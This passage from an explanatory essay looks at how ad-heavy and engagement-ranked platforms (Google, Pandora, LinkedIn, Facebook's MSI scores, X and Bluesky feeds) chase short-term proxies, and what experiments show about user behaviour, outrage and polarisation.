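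Cookies that survive for months may also belong to unusual users, which would bias the measurements. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that users' learning closely followed advert quality, and that there is no reason a cookie bias would produce that pattern. Their models are less reliable for changes to page design, and they are based on few studies because each one takes about three months.

### How many adverts people will put up with

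Google's result concerns clicks. A stronger claim, that adverts drive people away from a service altogether, has mixed support.

Some of the best evidence that short-term results can mislead comes from the music service Pandora, which gave different groups of listeners different numbers of audio adverts for 21 months. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) analyses the experiment and estimates that each additional advert per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. An experiment lasting one month would have found only a third of that effect. Only 18% of the reduction came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The rest came from people using it on fewer days or not at all, which supports Bing's decision to count visits.

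LinkedIn found a much smaller long-term effect. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied the minimum gap between adverts from three items to nine and used a version of Google's method to isolate the effect of members' learning. More adverts raised revenue and reduced interactions with the feed. Members learned to click on fewer adverts, but over three months this mattered much less than the immediate effect. Short-term revenue was therefore a fairly good guide for LinkedIn, although most of the long-term effects were still developing when Yan and colleagues reported them.

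The longest comparison comes from Facebook, which has kept a random 0.5% of its users almost free of adverts since 2013. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, some from this group and some who saw adverts as usual. They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month in exchange for a particular sum, and a few of those who accepted were paid to do it.

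People who saw adverts spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, but they valued it almost as highly. The median valuation was $31.04 a month with adverts and $31.95 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from $3.06 less with adverts to $1.25 more). Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that adverts may draw people's attention away from Facebook, which would reduce time spent without making the service less valuable.

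This is good evidence that ordinary Facebook adverts do little harm to the typical current user. It is weaker evidence about people who left because of the adverts, since the survey reached only active users. It also doesn't show what would happen if Facebook doubled the number of adverts. Four of the seven authors worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and a fifth had worked there during the research.

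University researchers reached a similar conclusion in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 1,810 American Facebook users to install a browser extension, which hid 82% of adverts for one group. Over six weeks, that group spent only 6% more time on Facebook and viewed 9% more posts and comments. This implies that cutting adverts by 10% would increase use by less than 1%. If people were slowly learning that the site had become more pleasant, the effect should have grown over time, but it had not grown after 19 weeks.

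For another group, the extension replaced each advert with one that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. These users clicked on fewer adverts, and in the long run their time on Facebook fell by 13%. Poorly matched adverts therefore reduced use more than the ordinary number of well-matched ones did, which agrees with Google's finding that advert quality drives users' learning. The experiment covered only desktop computers, and it could not test ads blindness directly in the first group because those users had few adverts left to click on.

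Showing more adverts can even lead people to use a search engine more. *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* (Sahni and Zhang, 2020) analyses an experiment with 3.3 million US users, some of whom saw less prominent search adverts than usual. Those users searched less afterwards, and Sahni and Zhang conclude that people preferred the version with more advertising. An article from their university, Stanford Graduate School of Business, explains that adverts can lead people to new websites that the ordinary results miss (*What people really think about search engine ads*).

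Sahni and Zhang infer this preference from how much people used the search engine, without asking them whether they were satisfied. As the Bing bug showed, people may also search more because they cannot find what they want. But the fall in use was larger among people who also used other search engines, which suggests that they took their searches elsewhere. The experiment compared two fairly ordinary levels of advertising and left out frequent users because of an error in assigning them to groups, so it does not show that a search engine could keep adding adverts without harm.

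A platform may profit from adverts even when they reduce use. In *Does Sponsored Search Advertising Augment Organic Search?*, Moshary studied an online marketplace that hid all its search adverts from 3% of visitors. The adverts reduced total purchases on the site, but they earned the marketplace more than it lost in commission. In that case, revenue was an accurate guide to the marketplace's profit but a poor one to whether shoppers found something to buy.

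### Query targets at Google in 2019

Google's researchers published their warning about short-term revenue in 2015. Emails from the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business show that the company's executives were arguing about short-term targets again in 2019.

On 5 February 2019 Jerry Dischler, an executive in Google's advertising business, declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, because search revenue was well behind forecast. In an email in the thread *Search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019), he blamed slow growth in queries, late launches of features that raise revenue, and weak demand from some advertisers. The emergency would end only when revenue had met its forecast for at least a week and the planned launches were on track.

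Search executives were already debating a proposed company goal of increasing commercial queries, such as product searches, by 2% that year. In the thread *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, Fox and Thakur, 2019), Shashi Thakur compared search to a shopping mall that wants people to return often but also helps them finish each visit quickly. Quicker visits might mean fewer queries in the short term, so he wrote that "we cannot finely optimize for queries unless we abandon work on efficient journeys". Kohavi and colleagues had found the same conflict between queries per session and sessions per user.

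A few hours before Thakur made that comparison, Nick Fox had written in the same thread that the advertising team had a clear target and worked towards it systematically. He thought this approach had led to strong revenue growth and to "2.5 screens of ads on mobile queries". If he was right, at least some mobile searches still carried very heavy advertising despite the earlier cut in mobile adverts. The figure for query growth was removed from the company goal, but only because a colleague feared that a leak would raise investors' expectations.

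Ben Gomes, who ran search, wrote that his team was "getting too close to the money". The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023) reports that he later testified he "did not care for queries as a metric", because a better product should help people find answers quickly. Google ended the code yellow in mid-March.

The pressure continued in April and May, when the advertising team wanted the Chrome browser team to reverse a seven-month-old change to the address bar that had reduced the number of searches. Anil Sabharwal of the Chrome team replied that everyone agreed the reversal would be worse for users, and offered other changes that would increase searches. In *Important SQV Update* (Dischler, 2019), Dischler asked him to reconsider because the sales team was about to miss its quota for a second quarter in a row. The thread does not show whether the Chrome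 team reversed the change.

These emails, which the Justice Department chose to support its case, show how hard it was for Google to keep queries out of its targets. Senior people in search understood the problem, but revenue forecasts and sales quotas depended on the number of queries. The emails do not show that Google made its search results worse to get more queries.

Google can also raise revenue by increasing the cost per click, the last term of its formula. In closing slides, the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) quoted testimony that the company has "pricing knobs" that affect what advertisers pay. Adam Juda, a vice president at Google, said the resulting prices were fairer but agreed that they were higher. Users who see the same page as before would have no reason to visit less often, so sessions per user would not reveal a price increase. Long-running experiments on users would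 not reveal its full effect either because, as Hohnhold and colleagues point out, they cannot measure how advertisers react.

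## Facebook: many reactions added into one engagement score

A company can avoid relying on a single count by adding several together, as Facebook did in January 2018. It began ranking its News Feed, the personalised list of posts that users see when they open the site, with a score called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Facebook assigned points to likes, emoji reactions, comments, reshares and other responses, then added them up. Much of what outsiders know about MSI comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to US regulators and Congress in 2021.

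### Why Facebook changed its target

Comments, likes and reshares fell during 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Facebook staff never worked out why, according to Hagey and Horwitz (2021) in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on the documents. The staff suspected that professionally made video was part of the problem, and feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

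In public, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg gave a different reason, citing research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, explained that Facebook would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and show those higher. Posts from friends and family would also take priority over those from publishers and businesses.

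Both reasons may have been sincere, but they call for different measurements. Facebook could measure commenting by counting comments, but to tell whether people felt better, it also needed to know whether an exchange had done them any good.

### How Facebook set the points

Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the documents, gives the points for the first half of 2018.

| Response | Points |
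|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different words or similar units. Facebook could then multiply the points by a figure for how close the two people were, using 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers. A significant comment from a stranger was worth 9 points, still more than a friend's emoji reaction. The reports disagree on the points for an RSVP, which Hagey and Horwitz put at 30.

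Staff had little more than a month to choose these numbers. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the survey seemed limited, because the document mentions no questions about the content of the posts or comments. The weights therefore reflected how meaningful the feedback was to the people exchanging it and whether it led them to post again, but not whether other people were glad to see the post.

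Facebook began giving emoji reactions five points in 2017, before it introduced MSI. It reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so showed a stronger feeling than a like, according to the Washington Post investigation *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). This is a reasonable way to measure how strongly people feel, but it treats "love" and "angry" as equally good. One employee asked whether the higher weight would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones (Nieman Lab, 2021).

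Zuckerberg once suggested that users could click "angry" to show they disliked something. At the time, clicking it made Facebook show them more posts of that kind.

### Two posts

Suppose that a holiday photograph gets 100 likes, while a story about a local dispute gets 10 likes and 20 angry reactions. All the responses come from friends, so no multiplier applies:

- Photograph: 100 × 1 = 100
- Dispute: 10 × 1 + 20 × 5 = 110

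The dispute ranks higher, although fewer than a third as many people responded to it and two thirds of those were angry. (Facebook ranks by the responses it predicts from each viewer. Actual counts keep the example simple.)

Comments count for even more. Four significant comments from friends are worth 120 points, more than either post has so far. Twelve significant comments from strangers are worth 108, so a post that a dozen strangers argue over outranks a photograph that 100 friends liked.

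### Why adding signals did not help much

Combining signals reduces error only if their errors differ. Suppose five signals each equal a post's value to its viewers plus an error of the same typical size. Averaging the signals cuts the typical error by 55% if the errors are independent, but by only 8% if they have a correlation of 0.8.

The errors in Facebook's signals were probably correlated, since a provocative post can attract reactions, comments and reshares whether or not people are glad to have seen it. A publisher who learns to provoke people raises several terms of the score together, and still gains if engineers shift weight from reactions to comments. The combined score is therefore still one target, and if every signal in it rewards strong reactions, they all fail together. Correcting it requires a signal that behaves differently, such as a survey answer or a response that counts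 against a post.

Facebook also used MSI to decide which changes to adopt. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, proposed removing a boost for posts that the system predicted people would comment on or share far down a chain of reshares. Early tests had shown that reducing this boost for political and health posts helped curb false content, and Facebook had already made that change. According to Stepanov's memo, as reported by Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider version but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

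### What staff found

Facebook's own tests in August 2018 showed that the new ranking did some of what the company wanted. It had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined.

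The documents conflict on time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that it fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while a 2019 research note described by Metz says time spent looking at the News Feed rose during 2018. The note also says MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and that by September 2018 Facebook was combining MSI with more video in 11 countries. By early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that pursuing MSI no longer increased visits.

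In November 2018, a staff memo reported that links to the online publisher BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The same pattern appeared at 13 other popular publishers and sites. A provocative headline could produce both the clicks and the negative comments, so the correlation doesn't show that the comments drew the clicks. Even so, a publisher that provoked an argument could expect more traffic.

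In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, low-quality political news and toxic posts. But good posts, such as true reports of corruption, also make people angry, and one employee pointed out that posts like these might be essential to protest movements.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the press exaggerated the role of anger, because people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". The weekly totals in a 2020 document were 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million "angry" ones. At one point per like and five per "love" or "angry" reaction, the "angry" ones would contribute less than 2% of the points from these three responses. Cato is therefore right about the feed as a whole. But Facebook ranks individual posts against each other, and a response that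 is rare overall can decide the order of political posts if it is concentrated on them.

### How publishers and parties adapted

In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the most divisive content was spreading furthest. His example was a BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals had trouble getting noticed. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

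He also had a commercial reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018. ABC News lost 12% over the same period and the right-wing site Breitbart lost 46%, so a divisive reputation did not protect a publisher when Facebook gave public posts lower priority.

Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same thing. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that campaigns negatively may prefer to blame Facebook. Still, they clearly describe adversarial Goodhart, which Facebook had already encountered with clickbait.

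### Reducing the weight of anger to zero

Merrill and Oremus describe a series of cuts to the weight of the angry reaction. The last column shows how each cut affects the invented story with 10 likes and 20 angry reactions, which competes with a photograph worth 100 points.

| Date | Points for an angry reaction | Score of the story |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 110 |
| 2018 | 4 | 90 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 40 |
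| September 2020 | 0 | 10 |

The first two cuts applied to every emoji reaction. In 2019 staff proposed giving "angry", "wow" and "haha" less weight than the other emojis because they were more common on toxic posts and misinformation. Facebook decided at the last minute not to do this worldwide. An employee later wrote that the company had chosen caution because it did not want to distinguish between emotions.

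Facebook cut "angry" to zero a year later, after research showed that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. It also raised "love" and "sad" to two points and stopped counting comments of a single character. An internal post on 15 September scheduled the changes for about 1 October. Staff had considered giving "angry" half a point and had asked the communications department which figure would be easier to defend in public.

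Once the weight was zero, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. Merrill and Oremus do not report how large these effects were. If the data scientists measured all the autumn changes together, the other new weights may have contributed to the results.

After the cut, a post could still gain points by provoking people to comment. At the 2018 weights, four significant comments would raise the story's score from 10 points to 130, again above the photograph's.

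Facebook also tried to limit harmful posts by halving their scores, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, while a few scored as much as a billion. A post with a billion points would still be at the top of the feed after its score was halved.

### Meta's replies and the limits of the documents

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told the Wall Street Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people would find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to deal with this. He conceded that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits. In August 2021 Facebook had said it was expanding tests that gave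 less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of selecting quotations to make difficult trade-offs look simple. He wrote that declining to act on a researcher's proposal does not mean ignoring the research. This is a fair general point, but his reply does not discuss the weights.

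In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former Facebook employee warned that many of the documents are posts and comments on an internal network where anyone could write about anything, including matters they knew little about. Because the copies hide most names and job titles, readers often can't tell whether an author took part in a decision.

That warning matters less for the weights, which appear in working notes about the score, than for employees' opinions about the score's effect on society. The documents establish what the weights were, that staff warned about them and that Facebook was slow to change them. They also show that angry reactions and misinformation were correlated. They suggest that MSI made political debate angrier but don't prove it, because they include no comparison with a version of Facebook that never adopted MSI.

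In August 2026, the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar testified in a trial in Oakland, California, that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*). His testimony supports the view that Meta valued growth over other aims. In September, a New Mexico jury saw testimony in which Zuckerberg defended an internal list of accounts that got special treatment (Law360, *Zuckerberg Testifies List Of Kid-Glove Users Not A Problem*). Neither testimony concerns how Meta weighted reactions in 2018. Readers can search more than 800 of the earlier documents in FBarchive, a Harvard project that has been open to the public since October 2023, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

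### Did the change make people more extreme?

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, offer a theory of why a score like MSI might polarise people, and a test of whether it did. In their model a platform ranks news items by popularity:

popularity = clicks + η × highlights

A highlight is a like, a share or another endorsement, and η (eta) is its weight relative to a click. People tend to click on items that fit their views or appear near the top of the list. They highlight only items close to their own views, and people with extreme views highlight more often.

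In an invented example, a moderate article gets 100 clicks and 5 highlights, and an extreme one gets 80 clicks and 15 highlights. With η = 1 the moderate article leads by 105 to 95, but with η = 5 the extreme one leads by 155 to 125. The extreme article then ranks higher and gets more clicks, which keep it near the top. Raising η therefore increases engagement but polarises what people read and takes it further from the truth on average. Germano and colleagues propose a tax on each highlight, which would give the platform a reason to choose a lower η.

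To test the model, they treated the 2018 change as an increase in η and compared how two groups' views changed after it. In Italy they used 26,558 survey responses from June 2017 to June 2018. People who formed political opinions using the internet became about 5 percentage points more likely, relative to other people, to place themselves outside the moderate centre, from an overall average of 36%. Their hostility towards other parties relative to their own also rose, by about 0.12 of a standard deviation. (The text of the paper says 0.9, but the figures in its table give 0.12.)

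Germano and colleagues used 11,234 responses from 2016 to 2019 to compare Facebook users in the United States with users of other social media. Relative to the other users, Facebook users became 4 to 7 percentage points more likely to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, from an average of 19%.

The comparison is informative only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. In Italy, their views had not been diverging before 2018, which supports that assumption. But the Italian survey had no question about Facebook, and the country held an election in March 2018 that may have affected internet users differently. Leaving out the months before the election made the estimates larger, but the election's aftermath could still have affected them. The American survey identified Facebook users but included questions about social media only at irregular intervals.

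Even if the change made people more extreme, the weight on reactions may not have been the cause, because Facebook also gave priority to friends and family and reduced the points for responses from strangers. Randomised experiments before the 2020 US election changed what people saw on Facebook without measurably changing their political attitudes. Germano and colleagues suggest that three months may have been too short, and that changing a few people's feeds doesn't show what happens when everybody's feed changes.

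### Feed ranking in 2026

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes several machine-learning models that work together and change often. Meta writes in a more detailed, undated account that the system has over 100 prediction models and combines their results into one "relevance score" for each post. The most heavily used group still includes a prediction of whether the user will "meaningfully interact" with a post by commenting, reacting, sharing or spending time on it.

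Some of the other predictions work differently from the 2018 signals. Meta surveys users on whether a post was "worth your time" and predicts the answer for other posts. The system now shows a post to fewer people if it predicts that a user will react angrily, a response that once earned a post five points. Meta does not publish the current weights.

Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content* says that after several years of tests the company would begin to treat political posts more like other posts.

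Facebook's engineers have also found that behaviour can be a poor guide to what people want, though they measured this for Reels, Facebook's short videos, and not for the main feed. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (Meta, 2026) reports a survey that asked viewers how well a video matched their interests. When Meta's earlier rules for inferring interest identified a match, they were right only 48.3% of the time. Meta then trained a model on the survey answers, weighted to correct for differences in who replied. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Facebook also began letting users add or remove interests by typing a request in plain language.

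## X and Bluesky: experiments that replace engagement ranking

To learn how engagement ranking changes a feed, researchers need to show people a feed ranked another way. Outside researchers have done this on X (Twitter until July 2023) and on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets people build feeds for other users. The usual alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. It doesn't use predicted engagement, so differences between the two feeds show what the ranking adds to a user's choice of whom to follow.

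### What Twitter's ranking added

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with a chronological feed for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, while an overlay hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, with the two sets mixed in random order.

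For each tweet, participants judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged its ideological leaning, whether its author was hostile to political opponents, and how it changed their view of each side.

The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

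| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean the average tweet picked by the algorithm was angrier than 68% of the chronological ones. The algorithm's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

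The algorithm made readers feel more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, since a platform wants people to come back.

The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to the choice of proxy. Users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order. In Twitter's internal A/B tests, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. Choosing a feed by time spent would therefore have favored the algorithm, even though users rated its political tweets worse. The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues would predict this result if angry political tweets appeal mainly to impulse.

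Milli and colleagues tested 26 outcomes and corrected for the false positives that so many tests can produce. They also had GPT-4, a language model, judge the tweets' emotions and politics, and its judgements broadly agreed with the readers'. But the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall. The study also covers a single moment for each participant, so the changes in how people felt about the other side may have faded within minutes.

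### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues used the survey answers to build a hypothetical feed from users' stated preferences, meaning what users say they want when asked. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 tweets 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want to see tweets like it. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random.

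This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, almost entirely because it dropped tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between them.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the goal. The new feed matched users' wishes better by design, but it didn't help expose them to opposing views, apparently because many people don't want to see those views. Milli and colleagues note that research by Agan and colleagues on Facebook found the opposite for groups defined by race or religion. There, engagement ranking increased exposure to the user's own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it.

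If a user wants to see 14 of the 20 tweets but the feed has room for only ten, the original rule drops four at random. Milli and colleagues also tried a version that drops tweets hostile to opponents first. This version greatly reduced the hostile content without giving users more tweets from their own side than the other two feeds did.

These results come from a pool of about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. Users might welcome civil tweets from the other side if the pool contained more of them. A platform has a far larger pool, but it rarely knows users' stated preferences and would have to predict most of them, as YouTube does with its surveys.

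### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Milli and colleagues measured reactions to individual tweets. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a feed changes people's opinions. The researchers worked without X's cooperation. Users could already choose between an algorithmic "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab, so the researchers paid each participant to stay on one of the two, chosen at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

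Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the default algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced four groups. 4,965 people completed the final survey.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans care about | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
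| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more than those who stayed on the chronological one, and their opinions became more conservative. The differences between the first two columns are statistically significant in every row, but none of those between the last two columns are.

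Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the index 0.02 in the same direction, with a margin of error of about 0.04, calculated from the reported p-value. This rules out a reversal as large as the original effect. About three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one, so a small sample alone does not explain why switching the algorithm off had so little effect.

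The algorithm did not measurably change which party people supported or their affective polarization (how much more they disliked the other party than their own). The changes in opinion seem to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

### Why switching off did not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues favour the explanation that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Some participants installed an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Posts by political activists made up 27.3% of the algorithmic feed and 21.5% of the chronological one. People who had switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists but no more likely to follow liberal accounts.

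People who turn the algorithm off keep seeing posts from activists they discovered and followed through it. At the end of the experiment, the researchers looked at what participants' chronological feeds would contain. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, posts from conservative accounts made up about 24% of that feed for those who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, compared with 15% for those who had not.

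People who had used the algorithm for years would have gone through most of this change before the study began. In the table, people who switched the algorithm on ended up with much the same opinions as those who had used it all along, which is consistent with this explanation.

Another possible explanation is that people on the chronological feed had to choose it, so they may differ from other users in ways that make them react more strongly to a change. For instance, they were older and more likely to have a degree. The result held when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for characteristics like these, but they can't rule out differences they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. Researchers could test this more cleanly by recruiting people who had never used X, giving half of them the algorithmic feed, and later switching some of that half to the chronological feed.

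The asymmetry affects the interpretation of the best-known experiment on this subject. Before the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues, academics working with Meta, replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The change altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of both sites, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarization over two weeks to three months.

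The 2020 Facebook experiment only switched the algorithm off, which did not change attitudes on X either. Its result is good evidence that a few months without algorithmic ranking will not change the politics of people who have used it for years, but it does not show how the ranking affected them in the first place. The experiment on X does not show this either, because nobody knows whether switching the algorithm on would have changed opinions on Facebook in 2020, which had different content and a different owner from X.

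Neither experiment found an effect on affective polarization. However, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment that left X's algorithm running but moved posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party up or down in the feed, which changed how people felt about the other party. Swapping a whole feed changes many things at once, including the amounts of news, entertainment and politics, and some of their effects on polarization may cancel out.

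### Three feeds on Bluesky

Researchers can't change X's algorithm, but they can write their own for Bluesky. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues did this for a study published in *Nature* in 2026. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how they randomly assigned 2,000 Bluesky users, all Democrats or Republicans, to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, imitating X and Meta, another was chronological, and the third was the team's own design, which they call "diversified extremity".

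This feed is based on the idea that a few accounts produce a large share of the hostile posts. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from Northwestern's business school, the feed reduces the visibility of accounts that engagement ranking would amplify too much, so that the posts a user sees better represent the whole network.

A hypothetical example shows why this can work even without analyzing the content of posts. Suppose a user's network has 100 accounts. Five post 20 times a day and the other 95 post once, so the five write 100 of the 195 daily posts. If 30% of the five accounts' posts are toxic, compared with 2% of everyone else's, about 16% of a chronological feed will be toxic. Limiting each of the five to two posts a day reduces this to about 5%.

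The two accounts of the study differ on whether the real feed also depended on posts' content. Northwestern University says the feed made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely, but Kellogg Insight quotes Brady as saying that the team made no "top-down decision about content itself". A fall in toxicity supports the idea that a few people cause most of the problem if the feed only limited prolific accounts, but it shows only that the software worked if the feed directly demoted toxic posts.

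Engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content the most. It showed users roughly 37% more of this material than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards. Kellogg Insight reports that political posts increased by 57.3% after the election, so the nearly 80% figure probably refers to outrage. The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxic content than the engagement feed throughout.

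Users of the engagement feed also came to overestimate how much the people in their network disliked the other party. They misjudged what their network thought of toxic posts too, but the two accounts differ on the direction. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts", while Kellogg Insight reports that they believed their network was less tolerant of such posts than it really was. Kellogg Insight's version is more plausible, because both accounts call the direction unexpected, and most people would expect that seeing more toxic posts makes them seem more acceptable. Brady suggests that users saw toxic posts start fights and concluded that other people disapproved.

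*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four earlier studies, with 7,295 participants in total, that used a simulated social network. Engagement ranking filled the feed with moral and emotional political posts that favoured the reader's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal it was to post such things and became more willing to do it themselves. On Bluesky, by contrast, the engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. The simulation measured moral and emotional political posts rather than toxic ones, which may account for some of the difference.

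After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. Brady takes this as evidence that platforms can have both civil feeds and satisfied users. The result is encouraging, but the comparison is with engagement ranking, and a chronological feed also gave users a positive experience. Bluesky's users also lean left, and many may have had unusual reasons to want less politics after that election.

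### Toxic posts and time spent

An experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and co-authors, some of whom also ran the advert-hiding experiment on Facebook, suggests why platforms don't provide a calmer feed even if people enjoy one. One of the team described it in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. In the summer of 2022, 742 people installed a browser extension for use on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For some of them, it hid posts and comments that a model predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

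Over six weeks, people who saw fewer toxic posts spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day and saw and clicked on fewer adverts there. An index of engagement across all three sites fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect. They spent part of the lost time on other social media, such as Reddit. They also wrote less toxic posts, although the extension never hid anything they had written.

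Hiding posts leaves less to read, which might reduce time spent whatever the posts contain, so the researchers ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people and varied only how toxic the posts were. People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. To measure whether the posts made people better or worse off, the researchers also asked how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts in future. The results were mixed, but some toxic posts made people worse off while attracting more clicks.

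Beknazar-Yuzbashev's team measured time spent and advertising, which fell, while Brady's team asked Bluesky users about enjoyment, which rose, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A company that judged a calmer feed by time spent would reject it, but the same company might adopt it after asking users how much they liked the service. The drop in engagement may also depend on how the feed is changed. Moving hostile posts down X's feed in the re-ranking experiment produced no statistically significant change in the usual engagement measures.

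### How much to blame on the engagement target

The Bluesky study gives the best evidence that ranking by engagement, rather than some other feature of a platform, increases outrage in a feed. Brady's team wrote the ranking, so they knew what it was designed to maximise. X's two feeds differ in more than what they are designed to maximise. The algorithmic feed adds posts from accounts the user does not follow and tends to show posts that are already very popular. Gauthier and colleagues found that its posts averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Some of the anger that Milli and colleagues measured may come from this wider pool of posts.

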